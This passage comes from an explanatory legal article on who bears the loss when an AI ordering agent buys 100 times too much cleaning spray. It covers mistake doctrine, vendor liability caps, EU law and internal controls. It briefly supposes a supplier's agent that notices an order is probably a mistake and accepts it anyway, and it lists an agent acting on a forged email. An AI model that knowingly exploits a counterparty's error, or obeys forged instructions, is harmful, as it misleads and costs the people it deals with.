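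The majority's approach would probably favour the cleaning-spray supplier, since whoever programmed its system presumably wanted to accept orders quickly, not to trap customers who added two zeros by mistake. But the shop has an advantage over Quoine's customers because the quantity is a term of the contract. If the agent calculated 100 but wrote 10,000, the mistake is about that term, whereas calculating 10,000 because it misread a message about a delay looks more like a mistake about the circumstances.

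The shop would have a stronger case if one of the supplier's employees had noticed the error before the supplier accepted the order. This gives suppliers a reason not to read orders. The Singapore Court of Appeal limits that incentive by treating anyone who deliberately avoids noticing an obvious mistake as having known about it.

Under Mance's approach, the shop would need to act quickly. If it calls before the lorry leaves, the supplier can cancel at little cost. Once the supplier has paid for transport or turned away another customer, undoing the contract would hurt it.

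Singapore's decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere. American courts often follow the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of contract law. The table compares the rules for cases where nobody at the supplier read the order.

| Rule | What the shop would have to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Quoine majority, common law | The supplier actually knew the shop was mistaken about a fundamental term | The shop loses |
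| Quoine majority, equity | The supplier should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably | The shop probably loses |
| Mance's dissent | Anyone seeing the order would recognise a fundamental mistake, and cancelling would not unfairly hurt the supplier or others | The shop has a chance, especially before shipment |
| Model Law's optional article | The shop could not reasonably have expected the order, and the supplier knew or should have known this was unexpected | Depends largely on past orders |
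| American Restatement | The mistake was important, the shop had not taken on the risk, and the supplier had reason to know or enforcement would be unconscionable | Depends on past orders and on whether using an unreviewed system meant accepting the risk |

If the supplier also uses a language-model agent, and that agent logs that an order looks like a mistake but accepts it anyway, a court would have to decide whether the supplier knew about the mistake. Quoine did not settle this question, because both programs in that case were deterministic. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to judge a person's state of mind when software acts, but left the question to judges.

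No widely reported ruling from 2025 or 2026 establishes who pays when an AI agent orders too much stock. Companies may be settling such disputes privately. In a well-known 2024 case about a chatbot's advice, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

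Even if the shop loses the argument about mistake, it may not have to pay the full price. In American sales law, a supplier can usually claim the full price only for goods that the buyer has accepted or that the supplier can't reasonably resell. Suppose the shop promptly refuses the 9,900 surplus bottles, and the supplier resells them at 4 each and spends 1,000 on extra transport. The supplier has then lost 10,900 rather than the full price of 49,500. Its claim could be larger if it could have supplied the new buyers from other stock anyway.

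### Can the shop recover from the software vendor?

The shop might then try to recover the 10,900 from the vendor. The Model Law doesn't affect such claims, so they depend mainly on the software contract. According to Foley & Lardner, standard contracts typically limit the vendor's liability to the fees the customer has paid, often one year's subscription. If the shop pays 6,000 a year, a one-year cap would limit its recovery to 6,000.

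The shop might recover nothing. Many contracts exclude consequential damages, meaning losses that follow indirectly from a failure, and the lawyers warn that this may rule out claims for excess stock. Their firm sells advice on such contracts and gives no figures on how common these exclusions are, but a shop can check its own contract.

A warranty, which is a promise about the product, may not help much either. A vendor might promise only that the software will work broadly as its documentation describes. If the documentation warns that the agent can make mistakes, one wrong order may not break that promise. A warranty that the agent can't exceed the shop's spending limits would be much more useful, because the shop could test it and prove a breach.

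An indemnity is a promise to cover particular losses. Foley & Lardner recommend one for claims by third parties, which might include the supplier's claim against the shop. But the vendor could argue that the shop is simply paying for goods it ordered. To avoid that dispute, the contract should state whether the indemnity covers mistaken purchases and whether the liability cap applies to the indemnity.

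The shop also has to prove what went wrong. The cause could be the model, false stock data, the shop's settings or a lack of supervision, and the vendor might blame another company that supplied the data or installed the system. The shop therefore needs a contractual right to the agent's logs and to the vendor's help with an audit. It should negotiate this right before signing, because a vendor facing a claim has little reason to volunteer evidence against itself.

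The contract can also assign responsibility for particular failures. For example, the vendor could agree to pay for the loss if someone at the shop tries to stop an order and the vendor's stop control doesn't work. The shop would bear the loss if it had supplied the wrong pack size. A large retailer may be able to negotiate terms like these, but a small shop may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

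### Does European law help?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for certain harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, but it gives little help to a business that has bought too much stock.

Only people can claim compensation under the directive, not companies. They can claim for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, but not for purely financial loss. Property used exclusively for work is excluded too. The shop has only lost money, so even an owner trading under their own name would have no claim under the directive. The shop can still sue under its contract or national law.

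A patient harmed by a shortage might have a better claim. If a pharmacy's software failed to order insulin, the patient could argue that the software was defective. The patient would still have to show that the defect caused the injury, which could be difficult if another pharmacy nearby had insulin.

The EU AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI but doesn't compensate buyers for bad orders, so it doesn't fill this gap. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those used for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Ordinary stock ordering isn't listed, and a fixed reorder rule probably doesn't count as an AI system under the Act.

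Critical infrastructure may be an exception. The list includes AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. If a water company used AI to order chlorine, a missed order could eventually make the water unsafe. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people, such as water-pressure monitors, so software that only orders chlorine is probably not covered, though it might be if it also controls how much chlorine goes into the water.

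An agent that orders stock could be high-risk because of its other jobs. Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, hired two people as well as ordering bread, and choosing job applicants is one of the listed high-risk uses. A company with such an agent might therefore face high-risk duties that the bread orders alone would not trigger.

### Should the developer share the loss?

There is a good case for making the shop pay its supplier. The shop decided to use the agent, benefits from the saved work and knows roughly how much cleaning spray it needs. The supplier often can't tell whether a strange order is a mistake or the start of a big promotion. UNCITRAL similarly starts from the position that a business that uses an automated system in its trade bears the risk of what the system does.

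The shop may also be able to prevent the loss most cheaply. Setting a limit of 500 bottles costs 5 if it takes ten minutes of work at 30 an hour. If the vendor has 1,000 such customers, setting limits for all of them would cost 5,000 in total, while making the model less likely to add zeros might cost the vendor 150,000.

But some faults are much easier for the vendor to find and fix. An update might make the agent forget a few orders at every shop, and each shop might see only one strange delivery. The vendor could notice the pattern across its customers and withdraw the update. A shop can't inspect the model and may not know that it has changed.

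A low liability cap can make such a repair unprofitable for the vendor. Suppose a fault costs 20 customers 10,900 each in a year, or 218,000 in total, and fixing it would cost 150,000. If each customer can claim only 6,000, the vendor's liability is at most 120,000. The repair would cost less than the customers' losses but more than the vendor's liability, so the vendor would save money by leaving the fault alone, unless it expected to lose customers.

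If the vendor were fully liable, a shop would have less reason to correct its stock records or check its limits. The vendor would also charge careful customers more to cover losses caused by careless ones.

These arguments fit together if the shop pays the supplier and then recovers from the vendor any loss caused by something the vendor controlled. The supplier doesn't have to investigate another company's software, and the vendor still has a reason to repair it. The vendor should bear the loss from a faulty update it installed without telling the shop, and the shop should bear the loss if it removed the order limit. If both contributed, they could divide the loss. Current contracts often cap the vendor's liability so low that the shop bears too much of the loss, especially when only the vendor could have prevented the mistake.

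### Who answers for the order inside the company?

Many companies limit how much each employee can spend. A buyer might be allowed to approve orders up to 5,000, while only the finance director can approve orders above 25,000. Under those limits, if a person had placed the agent's order for 50,000, it would have needed the finance director's approval. A buyer with a limit of 5,000 should not be able to give an agent a higher limit.

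If an order exceeds the company's internal limit, the supplier may still be able to enforce the contract if it reasonably believed the order was authorised and had no way to know about the limit. The company should tell suppliers about the limit and, if possible, include it in the supply contract.

Ordinary accounting checks may miss the mistake too. Before paying an invoice, many companies compare it with the purchase order and the delivery record. In this case, all three would show 10,000 bottles, so the company would approve the payment even though the shop ordered the wrong amount. The comparison only catches mismatches, such as a supplier charging for goods the shop didn't order. If the same agent can also record deliveries and approve invoices, the company loses even that protection.

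American law requires listed companies to have accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's general or specific authorisation. A written policy can therefore authorise routine orders in advance, without a person approving each one. If the policy covers weekly orders of up to 500 bottles, an order for 10,000 falls outside it, and the company should investigate how the order got through.

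Directors can delegate stock ordering, but they still have to supervise the company. In Britain, they must use reasonable care, skill and diligence. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders who sue over poor oversight generally have to show that directors made no good-faith effort to set up monitoring or knowingly ignored warning signs. One order for 50,000 would rarely be enough to meet that standard at a large company. Directors would be more likely to be held liable if they had received months of reports about runaway orders and done nothing.

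For everyday decisions, each part of the system needs a named person, rather than a team, to be responsible for it. That person doesn't have to approve every order, but needs enough authority to change the limits or stop the system. Otherwise, the company is blaming someone for mistakes they have no power to prevent.

The right person to answer for the cleaning spray depends on what the logs show.

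| What caused the order | Who should answer inside the shop | Who might owe the shop money |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread a genuine message | The manager who let it act on such messages | The vendor, if the contract covers this |
| A buyer raised the limit for a promotion and never lowered it | That buyer | Probably nobody |
| The supplier started selling boxes of 100, so an order for 100 brought 10,000 bottles | The person responsible for product data | The supplier, if it failed to announce the change |
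| The vendor's update changed how the agent calculated orders | Whoever approved the update, if the shop had a choice | The vendor, within its liability limits |
| The agent acted on a forged email | The person responsible for checking suppliers' messages | The forger, if anyone can find them |

Disciplining the system's owner by default would be unfair, because the owner may not have made the mistake, and it would give staff a reason to hide problems. The owner should first check whether the same fault affected other products, since an agent that ordered 100 times too much cleaning spray may have done the same with bleach.

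Responsibility for the agent also has to pass to someone else when its owner goes on holiday or resigns. If the owner is the only person who can stop the agent, somebody else needs that authority before the system places its next order.
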